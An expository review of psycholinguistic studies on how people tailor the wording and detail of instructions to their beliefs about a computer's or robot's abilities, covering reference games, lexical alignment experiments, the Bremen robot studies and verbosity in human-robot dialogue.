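# How people adjust the detail of their instructions to what they think a machine can understand

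## What speakers adjust for a listener, and how it is measured

People who give a machine instructions have at least a vague idea of what it can understand. That idea may come from films, from their last bad experience with a device, or from how the machine looks and talks. It affects what they say and what they leave out. Psychologists and linguists have studied this effect since at least the 1980s, first with people typing to computers and later with robots, chatbots and language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it). Two common claims are that people say too much to machines they think will take them literally, and too little to machines that seem capable.

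A woman at her desk who wants a mug from the kitchen might ask her flatmate, "Could you grab my mug from the kitchen?" To a robot she thinks is simple, she might say, "Forward. Left. Stop. Take mug. Turn. Return." To a household assistant she thinks is clever, she might say, "Please bring me a clean mug from the kitchen, the blue one unless somebody is drinking from it." These wordings are only illustrations, and another person might trust the clever assistant to understand "mug, please", but they are enough to define some terms.

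The woman at the desk is the *instructor*, and her beliefs about the listener's knowledge, language ability and skill are her *partner model*. Fitting her words to a particular listener is *audience design*. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, gave this name to the way speakers mean their words for particular people with particular thoughts at that moment, and do not expect just anyone to understand. To do this, the instructor has to estimate what her listener knows. Knutsen, Ros and Le Bigot explain in *Generating references in naturalistic face-to-face and phone-mediated dialogue settings* that between people this estimate rests on common ground, the knowledge that two speakers are aware of sharing. An instructor has very little common ground with a new robot, so she has to guess what it knows.

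The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, a rule that Clark and Bangerter (2004) discuss in *Changing ideas about reference*. *Over-specification* is saying more than a particular listener needs in order to do what the instructor wants, and *under-specification* is saying less. Both depend on the listener. In a request for a clean mug, the word "clean" is over-specification for a flatmate who would rinse a dirty mug anyway. Leaving it out is under-specification for a *literal listener*, which acts only on the literal meaning of the words, without applying common sense, and may well bring a dirty mug. A reader therefore cannot tell from a transcript alone which fault the instructor committed.

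Misunderstanding can also go unnoticed for longer than not understanding. Hirst (1994) distinguishes the two by whether the listener knows there is a problem. A listener that does not understand knows that it has failed to find a single complete interpretation, while one that misunderstands does not know at first that its interpretation is wrong. A robot that stops and reports that it cannot identify the mug delays its instructor by a few seconds. If it sets off for the wrong mug instead, it wastes more of her time, and she may not notice the mistake until it comes back.

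### Three measures of detail

"More detail" can mean more words, smaller steps or more requirements. A step can be as large as a goal ("bring me the mug") or as small as a single movement ("left"). A requirement is a condition the result has to meet. The three requests for a mug compare as follows.

| Listener | Words | Size of step | Requirements on the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmate | 8 | one goal | one: it is hers |
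| Robot she thinks simple | 7 | six single commands | none |
| Assistant she thinks clever | 18 | one goal | three: clean, blue, not in use |

Her instruction to the simple robot has the fewest words, the smallest steps and no requirements, so whether it is more detailed than her instruction to the flatmate depends on the measure. It may also be over-specified and under-specified at once. The movements are superfluous if the robot can find the kitchen by itself, and "take mug" is too vague if there are five mugs on the counter.

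### Sharing the work of being understood

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that speaker and listener try to minimize their combined work, from the first attempt at a description until both accept it. They called this the principle of *least collaborative effort*. Older theories of reference assumed that the speaker works alone to find the shortest phrase that will pick out the right thing.

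The evidence came from a *reference game*, in which a director describes an item so that a matcher can pick it out. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each student with the same 12 tangram figures, which are abstract silhouettes made of seven simple shapes. The matcher had to put the figures in the same order as the director's. The pairs could talk as much as they liked and played six rounds. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. A figure first described as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front was called "the ice skater" by the end.

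The matchers helped develop the descriptions. In the first round, they asked for more description on 36% of the placements and offered an addition of their own for the director to confirm on 37%. By the last round, these figures had fallen to 3% and 2%. The short phrases used at the end work because the two people have agreed on them, and a newcomer with the same 12 cards might not understand them.

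Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs offer three reasons why speakers don't give a full description at the start. They may have no time to plan a good one, a full description may be too complex to take in at once, or they may not know what the listener will accept and have to try something and see. Wallbridge, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Spatial Referring Expressions in a Social Robot*, likewise start from the observation that people tend to under-specify first and repair afterwards. They built a robot that did the same when telling people where to place buildings on a map. In a study with 61 participants, they found that a partial description with running corrections could be more efficient than an unambiguous one. The robot spoke and the person listened, so the result concerns what suits human listeners. It still shows that a brief opening can be a sensible choice, and that an experimenter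 who counts only the first utterance may see under-specification where the exchange as a whole had none.

The trade-off fits in one line, although Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs did not write it as a formula. Let *d* be the amount of detail in the first wording, *s(d)* the effort that wording costs both partners, *p(d)* the chance that it fails, and *r* the effort of putting a failure right. Together the partners can expect to pay

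*s(d) + p(d) × r*

and the best *d* makes this sum smallest. Suppose that ten extra words cut the chance of failure from 30% to 10%. If a repair costs 20 words, the extra ten save only four on average, and the speaker does better to be brief. If a repair costs the equivalent of 100 words, because a robot has to trundle back from the wrong room, the same ten words save 20.

How much speakers shorten their descriptions depends heavily on whether the listener can answer. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, in which people shortened their repeated descriptions only if the listener could speak in return, and shortened them less when they talked into a tape recorder. Many machines have likewise had little or no ability to reply.

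If partners are trying to keep their combined effort low, each piece of work should go to whoever can do it with less effort, so the abler partner should get more of the work. This is a reasonable extension of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, but they do not claim it, and their partners were students doing the same task with the same cards. For example, a flatmate who knows the mug cupboard can tell at a glance which mug is meant, so the instructor leaves that to him.

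*References in Conversation between Experts and Novices* (1987), by Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark, is the usual human baseline for this kind of adjustment. Isaacs and Clark asked pairs of people to arrange pictures of New York City landmarks by talking about them. Some participants knew the city and others did not. Partners worked out each other's expertise almost immediately and changed their choice of proper names and descriptions to suit. Experts also supplied knowledge that novices picked up, which made later references more efficient. The adjustment is partly a change in the kind of information given, because an expert has to describe what a picture shows when the listener has never heard the building's name.

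In a later experiment, Fukumura's *Interface of linguistic and visual information during audience design* had 24 pairs look at photographs of toy figures. The speaker heard a sentence that gave one figure a role, such as "firefighter", and then described what that figure did next. In half of the trials the listener also heard the sentence, over loudspeakers; in the other half only the speaker heard it, through headphones. When the figure wore plain clothes, speakers repeated "firefighter" (or the equivalent) in 67% of descriptions if the listener had heard the sentence and in 40% if not. When the figure wore the uniform, what the listener had heard made no reliable difference, since anybody could see who the firefighter was. Across both kinds of clothing, pronouns fell from 14% to 3% when the listener had missed the sentence, and plain descriptions such as "the man" rose from 10% to 34%.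 Speakers were tracking what the listener could work out, and they adjusted their descriptions when this affected whether the listener would understand. When they did call a figure in plain clothes "firefighter" to a listener who had missed the sentence, the listener could usually have guessed which figure they meant, because the other one was always an unlikely candidate (a small child, say).

### Two predictions for a weak listener

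One argument is that an instructor who believes the listener is weak should say more. A listener without common sense cannot fill gaps, so each gap is likely to cause a failure, and *p(d)* drops steeply as she adds detail. If the machine also cannot ask questions, *r* goes up. On this view, she should tell the robot which mug, which shelf and which way up.

The other line of reasoning is that she should say less. A listener with poor language may struggle with each additional clause, in which case *p(d)* rises as she adds detail, and "take mug" is safer than "the blue one unless somebody is drinking from it."

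Both predictions follow from the instructor's belief that the machine is weak, but one assumes she thinks it lacks knowledge and the other assumes she thinks it lacks language. The phrase "simple robot" suggests both weaknesses. She can also satisfy both predictions by splitting the task into many tiny commands, so that each utterance is short but the whole may be long. Two experimenters could then draw opposite conclusions from the same recording if one counts words per utterance and the other counts words per task. The belief that a machine is strong is also ambiguous. The instructor may leave more to it, as she would to a more capable partner, or give it many conditions because she trusts it to follow them.

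Both predictions assume that instructors act on their partner model, but people do so unevenly. Speakers can be *egocentric*, which here means only that they speak from their own viewpoint rather than their partner's (*othercentric*). Fukumura describes an earlier experiment with Roger van Gompel in which speakers first told a listener about a mermaid and an admiral. A second sentence then mentioned one of the two again, and sometimes only the speaker heard it. Speakers were more likely to call the admiral "he" if that sentence had mentioned him, whether or not the listener had heard it. William Horton and Boaz Keysar (1996) found that speakers took account of what they shared with a listener when they had time, but not under time pressure. They proposed that people plan from their own viewpoint and correct afterwards if they can.

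An instructor can reasonably start by assuming that a flatmate sees things as she does, but the same assumption may be badly wrong for a robot. The resulting omissions are hard to catch because they concern things so obvious to her that she never considers saying them. She may sincerely believe that the robot is stupid and spell out every turn on the way to the kitchen, yet still forget to ask for a clean mug. A small difference between instructions to two listeners is therefore weak evidence that the instructor thought the listeners were alike.

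### Holding the machine's behaviour fixed

Directly comparing how people talk to a person with how they talk to a real machine can't separate two causes of any difference. The instructor believes different things about the two partners, and the partners also behave differently. If a machine misreads the first request, the instructor will phrase the second differently, whatever they thought of the machine beforehand.

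The usual remedy is a *Wizard-of-Oz study*, an experiment in which a hidden person or a script plays the part of the machine. The experimenter can then give every participant the same replies, with the same delays and mistakes, and vary only whether participants think they are dealing with a person or a program, or how the program is described (for example, as basic or advanced). If the groups' instructions still differ, the cause is what participants believed about their partner. This works only as long as participants accept the story and the hidden person sticks to the script. The comparison is also most reliable early on, because after ten identical replies both groups have seen the same evidence and may have revised their partner models towards each other. The method measures how much people adjust, but not whether their extra words were over-specification. That depends on what a real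 machine of that kind would have needed, and in these studies there is often no such machine.

Early comparisons already showed that these adjustments are hard to measure. Alan Kennedy and colleagues, in *Dialogue with machines* (1988), found that people addressing a computer wrote shorter utterances, with a less varied vocabulary and fewer pronouns, than people addressing a person. The shorter utterances fit the prediction that people say less to a weak listener, but the drop in pronouns suggests more explicit wording, because a writer who avoids "it" usually has to name the thing again. Susan Brennan, in *Conversation with and through computers* (1991), compared typed conversations with a simulated computer and with a human partner. People gave the computer significantly fewer acknowledgments, such as "okay" and "thanks", which lowers the word count without removing information about the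 task. With both partners, they expected each turn to connect with the next, and the style of the partner's replies shaped what they typed afterwards. This effect of style is close to what psychologists call *alignment* of wording, the reuse of a partner's words or sentence forms, and it can change the length of an instruction even when the instructor's opinion of the machine stays the same.

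## Naming pictures for a computer called basic or advanced

A picture name is about the shortest instruction a person can give a machine. Someone who sees a bench on a screen and types its name so that her partner can pick out the same picture has no steps to order or requirements to list, but she can still choose between "bench" and "seat". Psychologists have used that choice to test whether people's partner models, their beliefs about what a partner can understand, affect the words they use.

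Branigan, Pickering and colleagues reported five such experiments in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (2011). Participants alternated between naming pictures and choosing the picture their partner had named. The researchers told them that the partner was another person or a computer, but a script supplied all the partner's responses. In both typed and spoken dialogue, participants tended to repeat the word their partner had used. They did so more with a supposed computer than with a supposed person, and more with a computer presented as less capable.

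### The bench and the seat

The group had developed the task in earlier experiments, which *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) reviews in some detail. The participant sits at a terminal that she believes connects her to a partner in another room. They play a reference game in which she alternates between matcher, reading a name and choosing between two pictures, and director, typing a picture's name for her partner. A program plays the partner even when she believes her partner is a person, so the group calls this a *reverse* Wizard-of-Oz study.

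Each key picture has two acceptable names, one that nearly everybody prefers and one that few people would choose, as the researchers established in a separate test beforehand. Suppose the partner calls the bench a "seat". The participant then names an owl, the partner names a button, and the participant names the bench. If she types "seat", she has very probably taken the word from her partner, since people on their own would avoid the less usual name more than 85% of the time.

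A 2004 experiment gave participants more reason not to repeat their partner's word. Two people who have settled on a word normally keep it, so participants first named an object twice, always with the preferred word, such as "bench", and both times the screen showed that the partner had picked the right picture. The partner then used an unusual word for the object, such as "seat". When participants next named it, they switched to the partner's word 67% of the time if they thought the partner was a computer and 15% of the time if they thought it was a person, although both groups had received exactly the same responses.

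In 2006 Jamie Pearson and colleagues left out the human partner and compared two computers that differed only in the start-up screen participants saw while waiting. One screen showed the words "Basic version", a 1987 copyright date and an invented magazine review that praised the computer's low price but noted its limited features. The other showed "Advanced version: Professional edition", the current year and a review that emphasized the computer's high price and sophisticated technology. Participants later rated the advanced computer as significantly more competent, although both had behaved identically and made no mistakes. Participants repeated words from both computers, but more from the basic one. There were only 20 participants, but the 2011 experiments found a difference in the same direction. In 2023 researchers still used this kind of contrast, comparing an old-fashioned computer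 with a modern one.

### Doubt, priming and politeness

Branigan and colleagues interpret the repetition as a precaution. The participant isn't sure that the computer knows "bench", but she is sure that it knows "seat" because it has just used the word. On this account, repeating the word is a form of audience design, and she should do it more the more limited she thinks the computer's vocabulary is.

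People take the same precaution with each other. Heather Bortfeld and Susan Brennan (1997) found that native speakers of English adopted clumsy phrases from non-native partners who showed signs of difficulty, such as "the chair that can go back and forth" for a rocking chair. Suffill, Kutasi and colleagues had people direct each other around a map to deliver objects, and found that speakers' reuse of a partner's names for the objects depended on whether the partner was a native speaker.

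The main rival explanation is *priming*. Reading "seat" activates the word in the reader's mental vocabulary, and until that activation fades, the word comes to mind more easily. This doesn't depend on what the reader thinks of the partner. Martin Pickering, who also worked on the naming experiments, and Simon Garrod argued in 2004 that most alignment between people arises this way, because it spares speakers the work of modelling each other.

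If priming were the whole explanation, people would repeat a word at about the same rate whether they believed a computer or a person had typed it. The rates differed by 52 percentage points. This argument assumes, as Branigan and colleagues mention, that people attend equally to both partners. Someone who reads a computer's words more carefully than a person's might also remember them better. Priming may well account for part of the repetition in both groups, and the 2010 review allows for that.

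Politeness is a weaker explanation because it can't account for the extra repetition with computers. A speaker may repeat her partner's word because choosing another would look like a correction, and Clifford Nass and colleagues had shown that people follow rules of politeness even with computers. But it is hard to see why anyone would be more polite to a computer than to a person.

In the 2004 experiment, the participant had typed "bench" twice and had twice seen the computer choose the bench. She had no obvious reason to think it didn't know the word, yet participants dropped their own word two-thirds of the time. With a human partner, this kind of feedback does seem to reassure people. Pearson and colleagues repeated the task with partners they described as native or non-native speakers of English. Participants repeated the non-native speaker's words more, but only when they got no feedback.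 Once the screen confirmed that the partner had understood their own word, the difference disappeared. In a chapter of Fischer's *How People Talk to Computers, Robots, and Other Artificial Communication Partners* (2006), Holly Branigan and Jamie Pearson write that speakers quickly revise their beliefs about a person, but feedback does not change what they believe about a computer.

The 2010 review hypothesizes that users stay cautious because a computer's success with one word is little evidence that it will understand the next. People learn languages in a fairly predictable order, so a speaker who hears a foreigner use one difficult word can guess at many others that he knows. Speakers can't make the same guess about a computer, because a program for bankers might have dozens of terms for financial instruments but lack some of the most common nouns in the language.

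This explains caution about new words better than it explains why somebody would abandon a word that has already worked twice for the same picture. It may matter more that switching takes almost no effort, since "seat" is as short as "bench" and she has just read it. If partners try to keep their combined effort low, a slight doubt, or a vague feeling that a machine is safer with its own terms, could be enough to make her switch. In that case, the 67% shows that doubt was common but not that it was strong.

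### Grammar and synthetic voices

Some evidence, including some from the same group, goes against any effect of belief. *Syntactic alignment between computers and people* (2003), by Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, looked at sentence structure. A participant who has just read "the chef handing the swimmer the jug" tends to describe the next picture as "the pirate showing the sailor the cake". After "the chef handing the jug to the swimmer", she is more likely to write "the pirate showing the cake to the sailor". The researchers found that this tendency was very strong whether participants believed their partner was a person or a computer. They concluded that beliefs about the partner's mental states did not seem to matter.

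Their 2010 review gives a more complicated account of the same experiment. When the two descriptions had different verbs, people repeated the structure equally often for both partners. When the verb was the same, they repeated it more for the computer. The group took this as evidence that belief had an effect. They suggested that when both sentences have the same verb and the participant's own sentence is visible on the screen, people may notice that they have a choice of structure and begin to use it strategically. That is possible, but the group had first drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the experiment.

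In *Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices*, Cowan, Branigan and colleagues (2015) moved the test from typing to speech. Participants described pictures to a human partner, a computer with a humanlike voice or a computer with a robotic voice. Listeners had rated the humanlike voice as more advanced, flexible and competent. The first experiment used sentences like the one about the chef and the jug, where English speakers have no strong preference between structures. The second used phrases like "the red circle" and "the circle that's red". People prefer the first form about 95% of the time, so a speaker who copies the second is more likely to notice doing something unusual. Participants copied their partner's structure in both experiments, and the amount of copying did not differ significantly between the two voices or between human and computer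 partners.

A related experiment is harder to reconcile with the 2011 result, because it concerned words. Cowan reports in *Let's Talk about Dialogue* that he and Branigan also tested whether the voices affected people's reuse of a partner's words. The voices had no effect, although people thought less of the robotic voice as a conversational partner. Participants also didn't reuse a computer's words more than a person's. Cowan thinks priming better explains these results.

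The findings on grammar can reasonably be reconciled, because a cautious speaker has less to gain by copying a structure than by copying a word. A listener that lacks the word "bench" can't understand it, but one that knows "chef", "jug" and "swimmer" can probably cope with either order. This doesn't explain Cowan's result on words, and neither does the change from typing to speech, since the 2011 experiments included spoken dialogue. A synthetic voice may be a weaker hint than a screen labelled "Basic version", but the contrast between a computer and a human is not a weak hint, and Cowan found no difference there.

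The two sets of results on words therefore conflict, and Branigan is an author of both. Cowan suggests that belief may matter only when the partner's limitations have become obvious, for example after an error, or when a failure would be serious. Neither condition held in the bench task, where the partner made no mistakes and very little was at stake. The evidence shows at most that belief can have a large effect on word choice, under conditions that nobody has yet identified.

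### What feedback adds

In *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent* (2023), Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski asked 120 students at the University of California, San Diego, to order office supplies with a simulated conversational agent that, unlike the partner in the bench task, did not understand everything. In each of six rounds, the agent first ordered eight items by name, and the student picked each one from four pictures. Then they swapped roles, and the student typed the names of the same eight items. About half of the pictures had two acceptable names, and for these the agent always used the less common one, such as "sofa" for a couch.

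The agent always found the right picture when a student typed "sofa", but its response to "couch" depended on the group. A control group typed names without having seen the agent's orders. Each group had 30 students.

| Had students seen the agent's words? | Did the agent accept the usual word ("couch")? | How often students typed the less usual word ("sofa") |
|---|---|---|
| No (control) | not varied | 21.7% |
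| Yes | always | 66.5% |
| Yes | half the time, at random | 72.2% |
| Yes | never | 76.4% |

Seeing the agent's words added about 45 percentage points, and consistent rejection of the usual word added another 10. Among the three groups that had seen the agent's words, only the difference between "always" and "never" was statistically reliable. Ostrand and colleagues infer that people expect a conversational agent to understand little before they start using it, and that this expectation influences them far more than the particular agent's behavior does.

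The students also adopted the agent's words quickly. Ostrand and colleagues divided the session into thirds and found no reliable change from one to the next, so any adjustment the students made came within the first two rounds.

The paper gives two arguments against priming. On average, seven other items came between seeing a word and having to type it, which should weaken any immediate effect. Priming alone would also have produced the same rate in all three groups. This second argument is sound, but it applies only to the 10 points that separate the groups. Priming could still account for much of the other 45, because no group of students believed they were ordering from a person. Branigan's group found a rate of 15% with a supposed person, which suggests that priming by itself is weak. But those participants had already used their own word twice, which gave them a reason to resist the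 new one.

The design also shows how a low opinion of a machine can persist because people act on it. A student in the "always" group who typed "sofa" from the first round onwards got her supplies but never found out that "couch" would have worked just as well, so she kept her doubts about the computer.

Errors can also lead people to try new words instead of adopting the machine's. In *Do (and say) as I say*, Koulouri, Lauria and Macredie (2014) studied longer exchanges between users and a simulated system, in which each side picked up words from the other and the shared vocabulary gradually shrank and settled. When either side made an error, this process broke down for a while and users tended to introduce new words. When "couch" failed for Ostrand's students, the agent had already shown them a word that worked. A user who is already using the system's terms when an error occurs may have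 no such alternative, so it is sensible to try a new word.

Koulouri and colleagues also found signs that people align deliberately. Users relied on shared words to make up for poor visual information, and they rated exchanges with less alignment as less successful. The ratings don't show whether low alignment made the exchanges less successful, because users may also change their words when a dialogue is going badly.

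### From the choice of words to the amount said

These results don't show how much people say to a machine, since "bench" and "seat" are both one word long. If anything, "seat" is vaguer, so a participant who adopts it to be safe gives the computer slightly less information about the picture. Bortfeld and Brennan's native speakers instead said more, replacing the two words of "rocking chair" with eight. A borrowed name can also carry more detail than the listener needs. Loy (2021), in *Speakers Align With Their Partner's Overspecification During Interaction*, describes an experiment by Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark in which partners agreed on "pennyloafer" to tell one shoe from others, and kept saying it when "shoe" would have been enough. Reuse can thus make a description longer or shorter, more exact or less, depending on the word the partner chose.

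Dunn and Cai (2025), in *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, measured how often people over-specify, or include an unnecessary adjective ("small red heart" where "red heart" would do). In their first experiment, British participants typed descriptions of coloured shapes for a scripted partner they believed was either a person or a computer. The partner either always over-specified or never did. Participants who believed they were writing to a computer over-specified in 39.6% of their descriptions, against 30.1% for those who believed their partner was human. This fits the claim that people say too much to machines, although Dunn and Cai also cite earlier studies in which people used fewer words or fewer adjectives with a computer.

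It isn't clear that a low opinion of the computer caused the difference in participants' descriptions. Participants later rated the computer's competence at the task 6.56 out of 7 and the person's 6.71, which was not a reliable difference. The difference in descriptions was also no longer statistically significant when the analysis included the 19 of 114 participants who had not believed the cover story. Including them would naturally weaken the result somewhat, since people who don't believe the story can't show an effect of believing it. The partner's habit had a much larger effect, with or without these participants. Participants over-specified in 55.7% of descriptions when their partner did so, and in 16.3% when it did not.

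## Steering a robot step by step when naming the goal would do

People who underestimate a robot may give it instructions it can't follow. Someone who thinks a robot is too simple to find a cube on the floor may try to steer it there one movement at a time, which works only if the robot accepts movement commands. By contrast, someone who types "seat" because she doubts that a computer knows "bench" loses almost nothing if she is wrong.

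Fischer and Moratz, in *From Communicative Strategies to Cognitive Modelling*, describe an experiment in which 15 people typed instructions to send a robot at the University of Bremen to objects on the floor. The robot understood only descriptions of the goal, such as "drive up to the right cube". About half of the participants consistently described the goal. The others began with directions such as "drive 1 meter ahead", and when these failed they tried even simpler commands, which also failed. Moratz, Fischer and Tenbrink (2001) covered the same subject in *Cognitive Modeling of Spatial Reference for Human-Robot Interaction*, published in an artificial intelligence journal.

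### What the robot could follow

The robot was nicknamed Giraffe because it carried its camera on a tall wooden pole. To interpret "the right cube", it drew an imaginary line from itself through the middle of the group of cubes and looked to the right of that line. It could then plan its own path and avoid simple obstacles. The designers had relied on research into human conversation, in which two people who can see the same objects usually just name the one they mean.

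Participants sat at a computer and turned round to look at the robot. The experimenter pointed at the target, because naming it or showing a picture might have suggested a wording or a viewpoint. If the robot understood the instruction, it rolled to the object. If not, the screen showed the word "error". Fischer and Moratz kept the feedback this bare on purpose. A robot that talked would have influenced what people typed next, whereas someone who sees only "error" has to come up with her own theory of what went wrong, and her next attempt gives a clue to it. Participants made about 40 attempts each in half an hour, 603 in all. (OntoSpace's *Human-Robot Interaction*, a web page that lists the Bremen experiments, gives 467 instructions for what appears to be the same study, so the exact total is uncertain.)

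For this robot, "drive 1 meter ahead" is over-specified and under-specified. It gives a distance the robot doesn't need, because the robot could plan its own way, and it leaves out the cube. In *Conveying spatial information in linguistic human-robot interaction*, Tenbrink found across several experiments that users often left out something the robot needed to know about one aspect of the scene while giving elaborate, redundant information about another. For example, "minus 10 degrees" gives an exact angle but not what to measure it from. Tenbrink suggests that users may spell out whatever they are attending to. If so, the amount of detail in an instruction is a poor guide to how capable the user thinks the robot is.

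### Down a level after each failure

Fischer and Moratz sort the instructions into four kinds, which they rank from the most difficult to the most basic.

| Kind of instruction | Example | What it leaves to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "drive up to the right cube" | finding the cube and the way to it |
| Path | "drive 1 meter ahead" | making the movement described |
| Movement | "start driving" | moving at all |
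| Means of movement | "engine on" | working one part of its machinery |

After a failure, participants moved down this list and almost never up. Those who had named the goal and got an error, perhaps because of a typing mistake or an unknown word, switched to paths. Those who had started with paths switched to plain movements, and some of them then to the means of movement. One person first told the robot to drive ahead to the right, then to turn 45 degrees, then to drive 10 centimetres. A few lines later, the same person misspelt "start driving", corrected it, and finally typed "engine on". Another participant asked the robot only to "move with positive speed in some direction".

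Only one participant departed from the order. He wondered aloud whether the robot needed goals or paths, and after two path descriptions failed, he tried goals. The robot happened not to understand the goal descriptions he used, and from then on he followed the same order as everyone else. Sessions that started with the wrong kind of instruction were so depressing that the experimenter sometimes tried to nudge participants towards another strategy, but they were very reluctant to switch.

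A speaker who breaks an instruction into smaller steps expects each step to be less likely to fail. This robot could not follow path descriptions at all, so smaller steps did not help. The speaker's low opinion of the robot led her to give instructions it could not follow, and every new error could make it seem even simpler than she had thought. A student could also keep doubting Ostrand's agent, but she still got her office supplies.

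Fischer and Moratz infer that people think each of these abilities depends on a simpler one. Reaching an object requires following a path, which requires moving, which requires working the wheels. That may well be true of driving, but the participants wrongly assumed that a robot that can do something can also understand a sentence about it. Giraffe could drive a metre ahead but couldn't understand an instruction to do so. The assumption is natural because people can usually understand talk about the simple things they can do. In a robot, however, separate developers may build the two abilities, as they did here.

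Some of the shift to lower-level instructions may have been ordinary troubleshooting. A participant who hasn't yet seen the robot move doesn't know whether it is switched on, so "engine on" is a sensible thing to try. But someone checking one possible fault after another would probably also have tried naming the cube, and the people who started with paths did not, with that one exception.

The participants who named the goal were mostly computer scientists working on artificial intelligence. They had never seen this robot, but they knew what researchers in the field were trying to build. The rest of the sample were students of other subjects and secretaries. With seven or eight people in each half, the split only suggests that knowing the field leads to a better partner model.

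### What people thought the robot lacked

Someone who tells a robot to "drive 1 meter ahead" instead of naming the goal may be misjudging its eyesight, its grasp of language or its intelligence. In *Methods for analyzing natural discourse*, Tenbrink favours misjudged eyesight as one explanation. She compared a web study with later robot experiments. In the web study, people looked at drawings of squares and imagined telling another person to go to the marked one, and most named the goal from the start. In the experiments, people stood in front of a real robot with boxes in similar arrangements, and most of the inexperienced ones left the goal out at first.

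Nobody had told these users what the robot could perceive, so Tenbrink thinks they may have assumed that it couldn't take in the scene. If so, they were right to describe the path, just as someone guiding a blindfolded friend across a room might say "a metre ahead". However, the two groups differed in more than their listener, since one typed about drawings and the other dealt with real objects. The comparison supports the idea that people instruct robots differently, but it doesn't show which belief is responsible.

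Users also seem to have realized that they were guessing. According to OntoSpace's page, participants often asked the experimenter or the robot for information they needed to word an instruction. Participants also consistently described left and right from the robot's viewpoint, which Fischer and Moratz saw as another sign of caution. Speakers otherwise do this mainly for partners with limited abilities, such as children.

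People can change how they speak to a robot without changing what they say, so their speech can show separately what they think of its language ability and its thinking. *Robot-directed speech* (Kriz, Anderson and Trafton, 2010) compared how first-time users talked to a robot and to a human partner. With the robot, participants spoke more loudly, raised their pitch and over-articulated. The researchers infer that participants thought the robot was poor at language and worried in particular about its speech recognition. But what participants said often assumed that the robot thought like a human, and the researchers conclude that participants believed it could process information extremely well.

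This looks like the opposite of what Fischer and Moratz found. When the robot didn't understand a path description, their participants took this to mean that it didn't know how to follow a path, while Kriz's participants apparently judged its language and its thinking separately. The results may differ because the two groups had different language problems in mind. Speaking loudly and clearly helps a listener that has trouble hearing the words, and people can think a robot hears poorly but is clever. Fischer and Moratz's participants typed, so apart from misspellings, they couldn't blame the robot's failures on trouble making out the words. Repeated failure will also have lowered their opinion of it. But about half of them had started with path descriptions before anything had gone wrong, which the difference between typing and speaking doesn't obviously explain.

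The inference about thinking is also weaker than the one about language. People changed their voices for the robot, so they must have been reacting to something about it. But a speaker whose instruction takes common sense for granted may believe the robot has it, or may never have considered whether it does.

In her chapter of the 2006 workshop volume, Fischer distinguishes users who see a computer or robot as a tool from those who see it as a social actor. Only some users carry over the habits of human conversation, and users' preconceptions affect their language at every level, including how much they align with the machine's wording. An average across both groups may therefore not describe either one accurately.

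### A fuller error message

A more informative reply ought to help users more than a bare "error", which can send them in the wrong direction. The Bremen group tried this in 2003 with another robot that understood only goals. In the first experiment, the robot could say only that it didn't understand. Users who typed their instructions succeeded in 64% of the tasks, and success took them four instructions on average. In the second experiment, the robot told users whether a word was missing from its vocabulary, it couldn't parse the sentence, or it couldn't match the description to the scene. Users solved 95% of the tasks, after two instructions on average.

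Tenbrink attributes much of the trouble in the first experiment to a habit that Fischer and Moratz had observed. After a failure, users typically assumed that their description wasn't simple enough and switched to lower-level instructions instead of just rewording it. From a message about an unknown word, they can learn that the word is the problem and that the level of instruction may be fine.

The improvement can't all be credited to the error messages, though. According to OntoSpace's list, the second robot always began by describing the scene, while the first did so only sometimes. When a robot has just mentioned the boxes, people have good reason to think it can see them, and the group found that such descriptions can encourage users to refer directly to the goal. The descriptions correct the partner model before the first instruction, and the error messages correct it after a failure.

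Some users in the first experiment spoke instead of typing, and the speech recognizer sometimes failed on a goal description that would have worked in writing. Users immediately concluded that the instruction had been too difficult and did not repeat it. A single recognition error could put them off goal descriptions, which were the right kind of instruction, for much of what followed. Once a sentence form had worked, users also kept it and swapped "left" for "right" as needed, even for arrangements that people would normally describe in another way.

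People can copy the form of the machine's own sentences. In a chapter of Fischer's volume, Tenbrink compared instructions to an autonomous wheelchair that gave verbal feedback with instructions to one that gave none. The wheelchair's output could reduce the variety of people's sentence structures and guide them towards what it understood best. This resembles the alignment in the naming experiments, but here it has a practical benefit. Users who adopt the machine's sentence forms may also discover what level of instruction it accepts.

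### Longer commands to a robot that copes

The Bremen robots understood a narrow range of sentences. But *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue* (Lukin, Pollard and colleagues, 2018) examined instructions from a Wizard-of-Oz study in which the robot could follow almost any clear request. Twenty users explored a space remotely by speaking to the robot through a microphone, with tasks such as counting shoes. They watched a map from the robot's scanner and could ask for still photographs. They had a list of the robot's abilities but no sample commands. If an instruction was unclear, the robot asked for clarification, such as how far left to go.

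Lukin and colleagues classified the 1,981 instructions by verbosity and structure. *Verbosity* is the number of words, which ranged from 1 to 59 with an average of 7.3. *Structure* is minimal if an instruction has a single intent ("take a picture") and extended if it has more than one ("face your starting position and send a picture"). There were 1,383 minimal and 598 extended instructions. Extended instructions tended to be longer, but length often didn't match structure. For example, "stop. take a picture" contains two intents in four words.

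The number of words or intents in an instruction doesn't show how much the user leaves to the robot. "Take pictures in all four directions" has six words and a single intent, but the robot has to work out the turns. Another instruction in the collection spelled out the same plan direction by direction in 16 words, but left out west.

Miscommunication was more likely when instructions had more words, although word count explained only a small part of the variation. The robot had to ask for clarification or say that it couldn't comply after 216 instructions, or 11% of the total (the paper prints 16%, but its own counts don't support that). The rate of such miscommunications was 8% for minimal instructions and 18% for extended ones.

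In the second comparison, the 18% failure rate for extended instructions, which contain two or more intents, is roughly what one would expect if combining requests did no harm. If minimal instructions each fail 8% of the time, independently of one another, at least one will fail in 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, of pairs. For sets of three, the figure is 22%.

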